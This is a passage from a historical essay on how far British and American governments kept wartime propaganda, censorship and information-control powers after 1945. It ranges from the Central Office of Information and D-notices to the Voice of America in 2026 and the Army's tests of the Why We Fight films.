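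John Boyd-Carpenter, a Conservative MP, accepted official advice on road safety and health but objected to officials issuing statements on controversial policy. Even if they told no lies, he said, they had to choose which facts to use, and they could hardly choose facts that showed their own ministers had failed. As an example, he recalled visiting Arkansas during the Depression. The state had started with 40 banks, he said, of which 36 failed in one year and the remaining four in the next, and he was told that conditions had greatly improved because fewer banks had failed.

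He also thought official publicity could mislead people more than a minister's speech, because it looked impartial, whereas listeners knew a minister was partisan and could discount what he said. Earlier in the debate Morrison had complained that another Conservative, Harold Macmillan, gave no example of party propaganda, and had promised to act on any proven case. When Boyd-Carpenter raised the question of how officials chose their facts, Morrison interrupted to say that they dealt with facts and did not comment on the government's merits. That did not answer the point, since true and politely worded facts can still be chosen to favour the government.

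Boyd-Carpenter was right by the definition of propaganda used for the wartime agencies, because the Central Office produced organised publicity meant to change what people believed and did, even when it only asked them to use a handkerchief. But he did not complain that the office stopped anyone from replying. Opposition MPs attacked its work at length, and newspapers were free to report their criticism. The debate is therefore evidence that Britain had given up censorship at home, but not that it had given up propaganda.

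The Central Office lasted until 30 December 2011, when a coalition government trying to cut marketing costs closed it and moved its remaining functions to the Cabinet Office. Government publicity continued, as it had after the MOI closed.

### Defence notices

Britain also kept a system of voluntary censorship, though it was older than either world war. In 1912 officials and newspaper representatives formed a committee to advise editors on which military facts to leave out. During the Second World War, Defence Notices became part of the censors' work. The peacetime committee resumed in 1945, and Rear-Admiral George Thomson, the wartime chief press censor, served as its secretary until 1963.

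The notices had no legal force. An editor could ignore one, but might then be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Acts, which made it a crime to disclose many kinds of government information. This combination of voluntary notices and criminal law was similar to the wartime one, but it covered fewer subjects, and editors no longer had a censor's stamp to protect them.

In February 1967 the *Daily Express* reported that the security authorities regularly examined copies of private cables leaving Britain. Harold Wilson, the Prime Minister, accused the paper of breaching two D-notices and appointed an inquiry under Lord Radcliffe (formerly Sir Cyril Radcliffe), who had run the Ministry of Information in the later years of the war. Radcliffe largely cleared the newspaper, and the government rejected his conclusions.

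The story itself concerned another wartime practice, the reading of people's cables. The Official Secrets Act of 1920 allowed a minister to order cable companies to hand over copies of messages sent to or from abroad, so officials could still read them as the wartime censors had, although they no longer cut or stopped them.

The Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee still issues the notices. They also preserve some ability to respond in a crisis, because officials and editors already know whom to call. But they are poor evidence that the war permanently expanded government power. The committee began in peacetime, and the Acts behind the notices also date from before the Second World War. The system expanded during the war and gained an experienced secretary, then returned to something like its earlier form.

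### The Information Research Department

The best British evidence for this view is the Information Research Department, which the government did not disclose to Parliament or the public. The Foreign Office created it to carry out a new campaign of publicity against communism, which the Cabinet approved in January 1948. Christopher Mayhew, a junior minister, had proposed the idea to Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary. The department's first head, Ralph Murray, had worked during the war for the secret Political Warfare Executive.

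Its staff collected information about life and politics in communist countries and wrote it up in briefing papers. They gave the papers to journalists, politicians, trade unionists and broadcasters on condition that nobody named the source. The department also secretly supported books and news agencies. Much of the material was accurate, but readers did not know that the British government had selected and paid for it. Most of this work was aimed at foreigners, though some was meant for people in Britain.

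The Information Research Department had been at work for several months when Morrison explained the structure of government publicity to the Commons in May 1948. He described the departmental press offices, the Central Office, the Economic Information Unit and the ministers' committee, and said that this completed "the general picture", but he did not mention the department. Boyd-Carpenter had worried that publicity from officials would look impartial, but readers could at least see that it came from the government, whereas the department's readers might think they were reading an independent journalist.

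Covert propaganda returned in 1948 with the Information Research Department, a new organisation that drew on people who had done similar work in the war. It had no power to censor anyone. Morrison's defence of the Central Office does not apply to the department, which chose its own message and hid where it came from.

Higgs would probably see this as officials finding a new threat to justify an old activity, which is how he explains the size of the American armed forces after 1945. But the Soviet Union was a real adversary with a large propaganda operation of its own, and ministers might have set up such a department even without wartime experience. The gap of more than two years also suggests a new decision rather than the old agency surviving.

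David Owen, the Foreign Secretary, closed the department in 1977. It had lasted 29 years, more than four times as long as the MOI. In January 1978, *The Guardian* revealed to the public what the department had been.

### American broadcasting abroad

Truman was as open as Attlee about keeping some wartime work. In his statement of 31 August 1945, held by the Truman Library, he called information work abroad "an integral part of the conduct of our foreign affairs". He asked the Secretary of State to design a continuing programme by the end of the year. He said private news and film companies would remain the main source of information about the United States, and the government would fill only the gaps they could not profitably cover.

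The Voice of America ended the war with 39 transmitters and programmes in 40 languages. It lost about half its language services in 1945, then moved to the State Department. In January 1948 Congress passed the Information and Educational Exchange Act, usually called the Smith-Mundt Act after its two sponsors, which gave a broadcaster begun under wartime presidential authority a firmer basis in peacetime law. Higgs describes the same progression in other agencies and considers a new statute more valuable to its supporters than a new agency alone.

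The Smith-Mundt Act originally authorised information for foreign audiences and required the State Department to let American journalists and members of Congress examine the scripts on request. It is often described as a ban on propaganda aimed at Americans, but Congress did not explicitly ban distributing the material inside the United States until 1972. In 1985 Congress tightened the ban and prohibited the government's foreign information agency from using its money to influence American public opinion.

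These limits support the opposing view, that the most dangerous wartime powers were given back. The Office of War Information (OWI) had addressed both Americans and foreigners, and Congress let only the foreign work continue. The ban also weakened accountability, because ordinary Americans could not easily see or hear what their government was telling people abroad.

Congress loosened the ban in an amendment passed at the end of 2012, which took effect in July 2013. The State Department and the broadcasters' parent agency may now make programmes produced for foreigners available in the United States. They still may not use their funds to influence public opinion there. Critics overstated the change when they said Congress had legalised domestic propaganda, since anyone with an internet connection could already read the Voice of America's website. But the law now depends more on what officials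 intend, which is harder to check than where they send a programme.

So the organisation survived under a series of parent agencies, and it kept broadcasting abroad and kept the equipment and skills to do so. Its legal basis became stronger than in wartime. The OWI's domestic campaigns did not survive.

### The Voice of America in 2026

The Voice of America is a surviving wartime agency that President Donald Trump wants to shut down. On 14 March 2025 he ordered deep cuts to its parent, the US Agency for Global Media, which put 1,042 employees on leave and stopped the broadcasts. Before the order, the Voice of America had worked in 49 languages. By October 2026 it was broadcasting in eight, none of them English, according to Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown*. Save VOA campaigns to restore the service, but its timeline links to the court orders and official reports.

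In March 2026 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, ordered the government to reverse the cuts. In September he was still asking officials to justify running the service at such a low level and to say how much they had spent of the $653 million Congress had given the parent agency for the year. That month the State Department's inspector general found that the agency had failed to consider many of the laws that applied to it. The agency had made most of its changes in a single day. In October the government argued that parts of the lawsuits no longer mattered because the agency had changed its policies and operations.

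On 10 November a federal appeals court ruled that the Trump administration had illegally fired Voice of America's director, Michael Abramowitz. Officials needed the approval of an independent board with members from both parties to fire him (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules*, 2026). Early in December a Senate panel voted along party lines to advance Sarah Rogers, Trump's nominee to run the parent agency, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Voice of America News*.

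These events partly support Higgs's account. Employees sued to keep their agency, and the laws that Congress had passed made it hard to abolish. But the government has lost much of the control it had over the service during the war, and some of those laws protect the journalists from political control. Roosevelt's officials could tell the service what to broadcast, whereas Trump's were not legally supposed to direct its content. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that officials justified the cuts partly by objecting to what the broadcasters produced.

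### Plans for the next American censorship

American censorship survived mainly in planning documents. The CIA's *Censorship Planning* (1946), an internal memo written by an intelligence officer that May, summarises Price's memo of August 1945. Price complained that the country had entered the war without a national censorship plan. The army and navy had separate and partly contradictory policies. Nobody had planned properly for the press and radio, and there were few trained specialists, no useful files from earlier censorship and not enough equipment.

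He wanted a National Censorship Planning Commission to start work at once. His memo covered the legal authority for a future Office of Censorship, its staff, the order in which to introduce its measures, and how to end censorship after the fighting stopped. He had disliked running censorship, and he may have thought that a civilian plan prepared in peacetime would do less damage than one the armed forces improvised in a panic. Still, his proposal meant that the government would never be entirely without a censorship system.

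Truman's staff passed the proposal to the Bureau of the Budget, which shelved it until the National Intelligence Authority, a new body supervising intelligence, was ready to deal with it. The navy objected to Price's idea that a future censorship office should be civilian. The War Department was writing manuals and histories, but its planning office was about to shrink to one officer and three civilians. It also supervised the censorship that American forces were still carrying out in occupied Germany and Japan. The intelligence officer recommended taking over the planning, which he regarded as a security function.

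Nine months after Price's memo, the capability consisted of some manuals, a few staff and a proposal that nobody had adopted, which does not suggest a powerful agency defending its territory. The Cold War revived the idea. On 6 March 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to nine people, six of them private citizens, naming them to run emergency agencies after a nuclear attack or similar disaster. CONELRAD's *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004) identifies Theodore Koop, a vice-president of CBS, as the future head of an Emergency Censorship Agency.

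Koop had been one of Price's assistants during the war, so Eisenhower was in effect keeping an experienced censor in reserve. CONELRAD is a website about Cold War popular culture, but it obtained most of the letters from Eisenhower's presidential library. Koop's letter was the only one still secret in 2004, but another document revealed his role.

From the 1960s until about 1990, the standby Office of Censorship also had premises, below an academic building at Western Maryland College in the small town of Westminster. LaFrance (2005), in *U.S. Office of Censorship/Wartime Information Security Program*, draws on a 1973 book by the journalist David Wise to describe the plan for the site. After a nuclear attack, a team of eight would supervise thousands of censors around the country, who would censor the American news media and all communications entering or leaving the United States.

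Price had legal control over messages crossing the border but could only make requests of American newspapers. If Wise was right that the later programme was to censor both the messages and the newspapers, it may have gone further than the system it was meant to revive. That depends on whether the planners expected editors to comply voluntarily, as they had in 1942. The team did have a "Censorship Code" to guide it.

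Stored capability is the only layer that clearly survived in these plans. The activity had ended at home, and the organisation existed only as designated people and prepared rooms. The defence that worked for Britain's Central Office is weak here, because the whole purpose of the plans was censorship. A better defence is that the planners were preparing for nuclear war, and no president ever put their plans into effect. But the government kept the system secret, so voters could not decide whether they wanted it.

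### Draft orders and section 606

Presidents also keep emergency orders written in advance and ready to sign, known as presidential emergency action documents. The first date from Eisenhower's time, when planners feared that a nuclear attack would leave no time for drafting. There were 56 in 2017. The government has never released one, but researchers have learned something about them from other official papers. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, earlier versions authorised the censorship of news reports.

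Nobody outside the government knows whether any current draft still provides for news censorship. The institute has found no evidence that presidents have shown the documents to the relevant committees of Congress. Some of what is known comes from a review that George W. Bush's administration began in 2004. His presidential library gave researchers more than 500 pages about that review and later ones, but withheld another 6,000.

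The released pages show that at least one draft order was designed to use the President's emergency power over communications. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) reports that Bush's officials appear to have added three more on the same subject. The power comes from section 606 of the Communications Act, which let Roosevelt take over radio stations and is still law, now numbered section 706.

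Congress has broadened the section twice. In January 1942 it added telephone and telegraph systems, which the President can close or take over if he proclaims a state or threat of war. In 1951 it extended the radio power to other devices whose signals might guide enemy aircraft. The Brennan Center warns that a president might now claim that "wire communication" includes the internet. One of Bush's national security officials wrote in a handwritten note that the law was "very broad".

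Here both the legal power and the preparations for using it have survived. The statute lets a president have a network closed or seized, and a draft order saves the time that lawyers would need to work out how to use that authority. The power is cruder than cutting sentences from a newspaper, and a court might refuse to apply the statute's wartime wording to the internet.

A bill introduced in 2020 to remove much of this authority did not pass. Under the wire provision, any use of the power must end within six months after the war or threat of war is over, and Congress can stop it sooner, but Congress set no date for the power itself to expire.

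## The view that there was little power to give back

A number of officials and historians have doubted that the wartime agencies had real power over opinion. People who believe that democracies gave up their wartime control over information assume that the agencies had this power, and so do people who believe that democracies kept much of that control. If the Ministry of Information (MOI) and the Office of War Information (OWI) never controlled what people believed, the British and American governments lost very little by closing them, and their closure is poor evidence that a democracy will give up a tool that works.

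The few good tests of wartime propaganda mostly support these doubts. Propaganda taught people facts and sometimes changed how they interpreted them, but it rarely made people more eager to fight or to change their habits. Governments were better at keeping news from the public, and that power belonged mainly to ministers and the armed forces.

### "Efficiency, but not power"

Sir Cyril Radcliffe, Director-General of the Ministry of Information, argued in the closing chapter of his survey for the ministry that such a body in a democracy "should seek efficiency, but not power". A totalitarian propaganda agency exists to dominate citizens' minds, so its officials judge themselves by how many channels they control and how well those channels agree. Radcliffe thought this model tempted British publicity men, who had learned their trade on advertising campaigns. He saw no harm in it for getting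 people to eat potatoes or burn less coal, but he thought it would be disastrous in politics for a government to have a ministry that could impose its views on the press.

He therefore wanted the MOI to supply and supplement the work of independent newspapers, broadcasters and film-makers. He was glad that it had rejected suggestions to use the theatre for national propaganda. He also denied that the ministry was responsible for people's morale, and thought it would lose any influence over morale if it claimed to be in charge of it.

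But this was advice about how a ministry ought to behave, and Radcliffe gave it because he thought the danger "very real". Governments at war easily confuse their own convenience with the public good, he wrote, and newspapers had defended their independence much less vigilantly than they should have. His warning suggests he thought a ministry could acquire such power. He also expected that a future government could form a new ministry by regrouping the publicity staff that departments would keep in peacetime. He asked only that it plan the ministry openly, unlike officials in the 1930s, and not treat his records as a "blue print".

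Historians have stressed weakness more than restraint. In his 1979 book *Ministry of Morale*, Ian McLaine asked how British morale could have been so sound in the first two years of the war when the department responsible for it had such a bad reputation. McLaine argued, in a passage that Warner (1979) quotes in *Morale issue*, that a preoccupation with class cut the propagandists off from the public. They assumed that ordinary people "would need to be cajoled and wheedled" into accepting their duties, when the propagandists could simply have told people what they wanted to know.

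Warner rejected the point about class but thought even less of the ministry. He wrote that the government could have abolished it without affecting the war effort, whereas losing Churchill's speeches would have been catastrophic. He offered no evidence for this, and in the same review he called most of the MOI's posters effective.

Allan Winkler's 1978 history of the OWI likewise portrays a weak agency. On paper, Elmer Davis could issue directives that bound every federal department. But according to University Publications of America, he could not make the departments' own information offices follow them, because President Roosevelt never backed him. Roosevelt did not want a central office that critics could compare to Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry in Germany. The OWI was therefore weak partly because Roosevelt wanted it to be, and a president who wanted a stronger agency could have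 done much more with the same executive order.

These accounts mostly concern the agencies' standing within government. An agency could lose every dispute with the navy and still persuade the public, so those who doubt that the agencies had much power also need evidence about how propaganda affected the public.

### The Army's tests of *Why We Fight*

The best evidence comes from American recruits. Early in 1942 General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, asked the Hollywood director Frank Capra for a series of films explaining the war to new soldiers. Capra produced seven 50-minute documentaries called *Why We Fight*, and the Army showed them to hundreds of thousands of men. The War Department assumed that the films would teach recruits the facts and that the facts would make them more ready to serve, and it had a team of psychologists test both assumptions. Carl Hovland, Arthur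 Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the results in 1949 as *Experiments on Mass Communication*.

Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* describes the main experiment, which involved 4,200 men, half of whom saw a film called *The Battle of Britain*. At two camps, 3,000 of them filled in questionnaires before and after the showing, and another 1,200 did so only afterwards. The researchers paired whole companies that were similar in age, region of birth and Army test scores. They presented the questionnaires as a general opinion survey, promised anonymity and kept officers out of the room. To explain why the men had to answer twice, they printed "revised" on the second version, which the men answered a week after the film.

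| Answer | Men who had not seen the film | Men who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| British planes survived on the ground because the RAF scattered them around its airfields | 21% | 78% |
| The Germans bombed Britain in order to invade and conquer it | 43% | 58% |
| Determined British resistance stopped the invasion | 48% | 70% |
| Would rather join the fighting overseas than serve in the United States | 38% | 41% |
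| Unconditional surrender is important | 60% | 62% |

A difference of six percentage points was large enough to rule out chance. The film therefore had a very large effect on knowledge and a clear effect on how men interpreted the events it covered, but no measurable effect on their willingness to fight. It also did little to improve their general opinion of the British. The two groups differed by seven points on whether the British were doing all they could to help win the war. Lowery and De Fleur call this negligible, although it exceeds their own six-point threshold. Other questions about the British produced differences of only two or three points.

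The researchers got similar results from three more films in the series. In a summary that the Social Science Research Council published in June 1949, they reported "little or no effect on motivations" for all of them.

About 65 per cent of the men thought the film gave a true picture, and another 33 per cent thought it essentially true but sometimes one-sided. In their written comments, 27 per cent recognised that the Army meant the film to raise their morale or fighting spirit, and these men still tended to like it.

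Hovland and his colleagues suggested that newspapers and newsreels might already have persuaded many of the men before they joined the Army. This seriously limits the experiment, which measured only what one film added to the publicity recruits had already seen. Nobody could measure the effect of that publicity as a whole, because no group of Americans had gone without it. But earlier persuasion does not explain the result for motivation, since only 38 per cent of the men who had not seen the film wanted to fight overseas, and there were still many others to persuade. The researchers also mentioned family pressure and the fear of death, which seem likelier reasons.

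Tests after one week may have missed some of the film's influence. The researchers questioned a separate group of 250 men nine weeks after they had seen it. These men remembered only about half as many facts as men questioned after a week, but their views had moved further in the film's direction on more than half of the 15 opinion questions. Hovland's team called this a "sleeper effect" and could not fully explain it.

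Early in 1945 the same researchers found soldiers easier to persuade about how long the war against Japan would last. Germany was close to defeat, and the War Department wanted its troops to expect a long war. Two groups of 214 men heard a recorded radio talk arguing that the war would last at least two more years. Beforehand, 37 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of the other expected it to last more than a year and a half. A week after the talk, 59 per cent of each group did. Among 197 men who heard no talk, the figure fell from 36 to 34 per cent.

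The groups had heard different versions of the talk, one with only arguments for a long war and one that also raised and answered the opposing arguments. Among men who had reached high school, the two-sided talk led 49 per cent to lengthen their estimates, compared with 35 per cent for the one-sided talk. Among men with less schooling, the one-sided talk did better, by 46 per cent to 31. A propagandist who could give each man the right version would have persuaded more of them, but an agency broadcasting one programme to a whole country could not do that.

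So one talk of 15 or 20 minutes changed the minds of about a fifth of its listeners, whereas a lavish film did not make its viewers want to fight. Changing an opinion was a much smaller step than becoming willing to fight. The listeners also had no experience of the question the talk dealt with, so they had to rely on what others told them.

### What British officials learned from their campaigns

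The MOI relied more on monitoring public opinion than on experiments. For one early weekly summary, its Home Intelligence unit used more than 100 reports from around the country. Most drew on one or two thousand interviews each, according to the Ministry of Information's *Weekly Report by Home Intelligence*, but the report from the postal censors drew on more than 120,000 letters. Officials who doubted that they could lead public opinion were using a compulsory power, the opening of private mail, to track it.

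Regional officers also recruited volunteer contacts, about one for every 10,000 people. They looked for men and women who were "sensible" and "level-headed", according to a Morning Star review of a published edition of the reports. Such contacts were likely to reply promptly, but they were a poor source on what less level-headed people thought.

*Home Front Propaganda*, a secret paper written in late 1941 by Home Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Information, found little evidence that the ministry's campaigns to change people's state of mind had had any effect. One campaign, "Mightier Yet", encouraged people to be confident of victory, but they had been confident before it began. After another, the "Empire Crusade", people were still extremely confused about the status of the dominions.

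Appeals to change habits did little better if the new habit was conspicuous or inconvenient. Hardly anyone wore something white in the blackout when the government urged them to, but people obeyed its order to black out their windows, with the help of a few prosecutions. The unit reckoned that a forty-shilling fine did more to stop spitting than £20,000 of advertising did to stop careless coughing and sneezing. It advised the government to pass a law when a result was essential and to use propaganda to explain the law.

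The unit counted the food and savings campaigns as successes. The Ministry of Food had spent £565,000 on press advertisements and posters by May 1941, about a third of the government's total outside the savings campaign. Much of this money went on asking people to cook differently, which was fairly easy for them to do.

The unit called these conclusions "extremely tentative", and it held the government to a higher standard than an advertiser. When the research organisation Mass Observation asked people about an official leaflet on what to do in an invasion, 49 per cent said they had read it. That would have been an excellent result for a company, but the government needed everyone to know the instructions.

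After the war the Ministry of Information's regional officers disagreed about what they had achieved. The ministry's *Survey of M.O.I. Activities in Midland Region (No. 9)* (1945) argued that Churchill, the BBC and the press had completely overshadowed the ministry in stirring people's emotions. It also claimed that factories which regularly received the ministry's talks and films had performed no better than the rest. Another official wrote beside this claim, "He has no evidence of this."

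An officer from a different region came to the opposite conclusion in the Ministry of Information's *A Job Well Done*. He thought the ministry had met a "most vital need" and that its travelling film shows were its most effective work. He pointed out that villagers had clamoured for the films, but some had never seen a film before, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the films changed their minds.

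### Counting readers of the venereal disease campaign

In February 1943 the Ministry of Information (MOI) began placing newspaper advertisements about venereal disease for the Ministry of Health. Home Intelligence collected reactions from all thirteen regions up to 14 March. The MOI's *Public Reactions to the Venereal Diseases Campaign* (1943) reported that most people had probably not noticed the advertisements.

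The MOI had also commissioned a proper survey, which ran from 18 March to 17 April. The results appeared in the Wartime Social Survey's *The Campaign against Venereal Disease*. Interviewers questioned 2,459 people aged 14 to 50, chosen to represent the country's regions and occupations. According to the Wartime Social Survey's *Summary of Results*, 86 per cent had seen the advertisement and 72 per cent said they had read it through.

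Advertisements that appeared after 14 March may account for some of this gap, but much of it probably came from the way Home Intelligence worked. Its contacts listened for comments on a subject that people hated to discuss. When one factory worker asked colleagues whether they had read the advertisement, they said yes and then "closed up like oysters".

The survey counted the advertisement's readers well but could not show what they had learned from it. People who had read the advertisement knew more about the diseases than people who had not. But 63 per cent of the readers said they had known these things already, and only 11 per cent said they had not. Better-off people were better informed and more likely to have read the advertisement. Without a survey from before the campaign, the researchers could not tell whether the advertisement had informed its readers or whether informed people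 had been more likely to read it. Hovland's team avoided this problem by using a matched group who had not seen the film.

The Ministry of Information's *Summary of Information about Three Ministry of Health Campaigns* describes a later survey of 2,587 people. In it, 91 per cent had noticed publicity about venereal disease, but 15 per cent still thought they could catch it from a lavatory seat. The same interviewers asked 1,694 people about the "Coughs and Sneezes" campaign. About 69 per cent remembered it, and roughly half recalled that they were supposed to sneeze into a handkerchief, though the survey did not measure whether they did.

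The doubters' case is therefore weaker than they sometimes claim. British officials rarely measured effects on belief or behaviour, so they could not have shown that a campaign worked even if it had. Historians have not filled the gap. Military History Matters notes that even the long new history of the ministry covers its administration rather than the impact of its output.

### News that the public did not get

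A government can also influence opinion by withholding facts, and the agencies' critics have a stronger reply on this point. *Home Morale and Public Opinion*, written by the Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence in October 1941, comes close to explaining why. It ranked personal experience as the strongest influence on British opinion, followed by radio. Newspapers had little influence on domestic questions, because people knew about queues and shortages before reporters did, but far more on foreign affairs, which readers could not check for themselves.

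This ranking summarised officials' impressions, and it does not match another from the start of the war. Home Intelligence thought conversation mattered least, but a panel of volunteer observers, whose votes the Documentary News Letter (1940) printed, said that friends and their "own opinion" had done most to shape their attitude to the war, ahead of the press, radio and films. Even so, people had to hear about a distant battle before they could form an opinion of it.

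On 17 June 1940 German aircraft sank the liner *Lancastria* off the French port of Saint-Nazaire while it was evacuating British troops and civilians. At least 3,000 people died, and perhaps many more, in the deadliest sinking in British history. Churchill forbade the newspapers to report it. He later wrote that he thought the newspapers had enough disaster for one day, and had meant to lift the ban within a few days but forgot. The British press published the story in late July, after American newspapers had broken it.

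Churchill made the decision himself to protect morale, which Radcliffe said the censors did not consider. The MOI's weakness within the government therefore did nothing to prevent the ban. It kept a catastrophe out of the papers for more than five weeks, just as France was collapsing, and no poster campaign had a comparable effect on what people knew. It is much less clear whether the ban protected morale. The MOI later reported that many people had responded to the fall of France itself with something like relief that Britain had no more allies to let it down.

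Silence could also backfire. When Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, flew to Scotland in May 1941, British officials at first wanted to say as little as possible. The German media then offered several explanations, and British departments fought over what to release. Military History Matters concludes that trying to control the news only encouraged rumours and conspiracy theories. The British government could not keep the story to itself, because the enemy knew that Hess was missing and could talk about it.

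The atomic bomb was a far larger secret, and the American government kept it from its own public for years. The project employed more than 100,000 people. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request not to mention atomic energy, uranium or related research. A few references still appeared, but most Americans first heard of the bomb after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Congress had funded the project, though most members did not know what the money was for. Voters therefore could not debate whether the country should build or use such a weapon.

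Lowery and De Fleur point out that even senior planners in the War Department did not know about the bomb. The Army was therefore preparing its soldiers in 1945 for a long war with Japan. The radio talks that persuaded so many of them relied on a forecast that seemed reasonable only to people who did not know about the bomb, and Japan surrendered that August.

The secrecy worked less well against foreign governments. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and others passed details of the bomb to Soviet intelligence, so Soviet officials knew far more about it than the American public did. *Fortune* had warned before Pearl Harbor that censorship might have this result.

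Price's request kept the subject out of the newspapers, but the War Department controlled the secret information, and closing the Office of Censorship in 1945 did not release it. In July 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted information about making atomic weapons and their materials unless a new government commission decided to publish it. The restriction had no expiry date.

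## Why the agencies closed when they did

President Truman ended the remaining work of the Office of War Information (OWI) on 15 September 1945, a month after Japan surrendered. Britain's Ministry of Information (MOI) lasted another six and a half months, although Brendan Bracken, its minister for most of the war, had been saying since at least mid-1944 that he wanted it closed. A good explanation of the closures also has to account for this gap.

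The circumstances of 1945 explain the agencies' closure better than legal safeguards do. The war had ended in total victory, the agencies had few supporters, and many of their staff had other careers to go back to. People who believe that democracies gave their wartime powers back can point to expiry dates in the law and the legislature's control of money, which would still exist in another emergency. The one large exception in their favour came in 1943, when the war was far from won and Congress took away most of the money for propaganda aimed at Americans.

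### Expiry dates

Britain's Emergency Powers (Defence) Act expired unless both Houses of Parliament voted each year to continue it, though ministers could also end it early by declaring the emergency over. For much of the war the yearly vote was close to a formality. A Home Office minister recalled that MPs had renewed the Act without debate in 1942, and had used the 1941 and 1943 renewals to argue about detention without trial and law-making by ministers (Hansard, 1944). In July 1944, with Allied armies in France, several Conservatives used the renewal to demand a plan for ending the powers. One pointed out that the equivalent regulations of the First World War had lasted until August 1921. Sir Edward Grigg, who had answered for the Ministry of Information in the Commons in 1939, thought the war in Europe might have no clear end, because there might be nobody left in Germany to sign an armistice.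 He wanted ministers to return to Parliament at that point, explain how the emergency had changed and ask for whatever powers they still needed.

In the Lord President's Committee's *Review of War Legislation* (May 1943), Sir John Anderson predicted that Parliament would press the government to withdraw the Defence Regulations step by step. He thought ministers would probably have to promise to drop the most drastic ones early, and proposed working out which could go as soon as the war in Europe ended. As Home Secretary in 1940, Anderson had introduced the regulations against newspapers that opposed the war. By 1943 he was planning how to give such powers up because he expected trouble from MPs, which is good evidence that having to face Parliament affected ministers long before any deadline arrived.

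But the expiry date could not close the MOI, because the ministry did not depend on that Act. Leslie Burgin, a former Minister of Supply, explained in a June 1944 debate that the ministry rested on a separate, permanent law, the Ministers of the Crown (Emergency Appointments) Act of 1939 (Hansard 1944). It let the government appoint extra ministers for work connected with a war. Burgin read it as giving that power only while a war lasted, so a peacetime Minister of Information would presumably have needed a new law. This was a weak obstacle to keeping the ministry, because the Act set no date and a legal state of war can continue for years after the fighting stops, as it did in the United States after 1918.

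The Ministry of Information stayed open after the Emergency Powers (Defence) Acts expired on 24 February 1946. Three days later, the Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, told MPs that the Postmaster-General would look after it until it closed (Hansard, 1946). The expiry clause therefore helps to explain why Britain lost its power to censor and ban, but not why it lost its propaganda ministry.

The American time limit had even less to do with the closure. Title I of the First War Powers Act let the President move work between government agencies during the war and for six months after it, unless he or Congress ended the power sooner. In September 1945 the war was not yet legally over, so the six months had not begun. Truman used the power to close the OWI rather than waiting for it to lapse. The Cold War Radio Museum's *President Truman Abolishes Office Of War Information, Moves Voice of America*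 reprints his order, which cites Title I as part of his authority. Roosevelt had set up the agency by executive order, and Truman could abolish it the same way without asking Congress. The law allowed a quick closure, but it would also have let him keep the agency for months or years.

### The cut of 1943

In early March 1943 John Taber, a Republican congressman from New York, held up a 16-page illustrated life of Franklin Roosevelt that the OWI had published and a soldier in North Africa had sent him. Taber called it "purely political propaganda" meant to win Roosevelt a fourth term and a dictatorship. The Cold War Radio Museum's *How Congress Exposed, Defunded and Stopped Domestic U.S. Government Propaganda in 1943* is hostile to the agency, but it reprints both Taber's speech and the reply from Elmer Davis, the OWI's director.

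Davis said that the OWI had printed 561,491 copies of the booklet for $13,951.95 and sent almost all of them abroad. He wrote that the booklet did not discuss any election issue, and that an agency explaining America to foreigners could hardly leave out the President. His defense was reasonable, but he also conceded that a biography of Roosevelt in another OWI publication, the magazine *Victory*, contained improper material.

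Frank Kent, a newspaper columnist, said such a small matter was important because Republicans and the Democrats who opposed Roosevelt's New Deal were looking ahead to the 1944 election. Kent did not think Davis would knowingly campaign for the President, but thought some of his staff would do it "like a shot". He also defended Senator Robert Taft, who had accused Davis of commandeering radio time for a weekly talk. Davis denied this and invited Taft to point out any propaganda. Kent replied that stations depended on the government for their licences, so they would treat an official's hint as an order.

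Many Southern Democrats objected instead to *Negroes and the War*, a pamphlet of which the OWI distributed 2.5 million copies that spring. As Culbert and Mitchell (1986) recount in *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Information Control and Propaganda*, many black readers considered it racist, while white Southerners saw it as an attack on segregation. The chamber of commerce in Shreveport, Louisiana, protested that the OWI was using the war to put black people on "a social equality basis" with white people. Davis admitted in May that the pamphlet had gone out without approval from senior officials. Angry Southern members then joined Northern opponents of the New Deal, and in June the House voted to defund the Domestic Branch. Davis threatened to resign.

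The final law, the U.S. Congress' *National War Agencies Appropriation Act, 1944* (1943), left the branch alive but very small.

| Money for the year to June 1944 | Amount |
|---|---|
| OWI, total | $33,222,504 |
| Overseas Branch, at most | $24,000,000 |
| Reserve for work alongside military operations | $5,000,000 |
| Domestic Branch, at most | $2,750,000 |
| Film bureau, within the Domestic Branch, at most | $50,000 |
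| Office of Censorship | $27,800,000 |

Up to $500,000 of the Domestic Branch's money was for closing offices and paying off staff. The $50,000 that Culbert and Mitchell's guide gives as the branch's whole budget was the limit for its film bureau alone. The guide also states that the Overseas Branch received 92 per cent of the agency's money from then on, which fits the Act much better.

Congress also forbade the OWI to spend any money on pamphlets for the American public, and barred it from supplementing its budget from any other source. The second rule mattered because presidents had their own emergency funds. According to Time's *The Press U.S. Propaganda*, the Overseas Branch had been drawing on such a fund when its head, Robert Sherwood, first asked Congress for money.

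Congress closed down most of the President's domestic propaganda with two years of the war still to run, even though he wanted the money. This is the best evidence that a safeguard worked. If the Domestic Branch had kept its full budget until 1945, Truman would have had a much larger organisation to abolish, with more people to defend it.

Whether the safeguard would work again depends on why members of Congress used it. Some were defending segregation, and others were worried about an election. They left the Office of Censorship alone and gave it ten times as much money as the Domestic Branch, although it was reading letters Americans sent abroad. The Act limited the censors' spending on travel and printing but did not restrict which letters they could open. Members were guarding against an agency that might win votes for their opponents, a narrower aim than protecting liberty, but one that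 is likely to last as long as parties compete for office.

The House of Commons had no similar power in practice. In June 1944, MPs debated the MOI on a motion for a token £50, of which the ministry's share was £10, and ended the debate without voting on it. A British government normally commands a majority in the Commons, and the wartime coalition's was enormous, so MPs who disliked the ministry could complain about it but had no realistic way to take away its funding.

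### The campaign in the Commons

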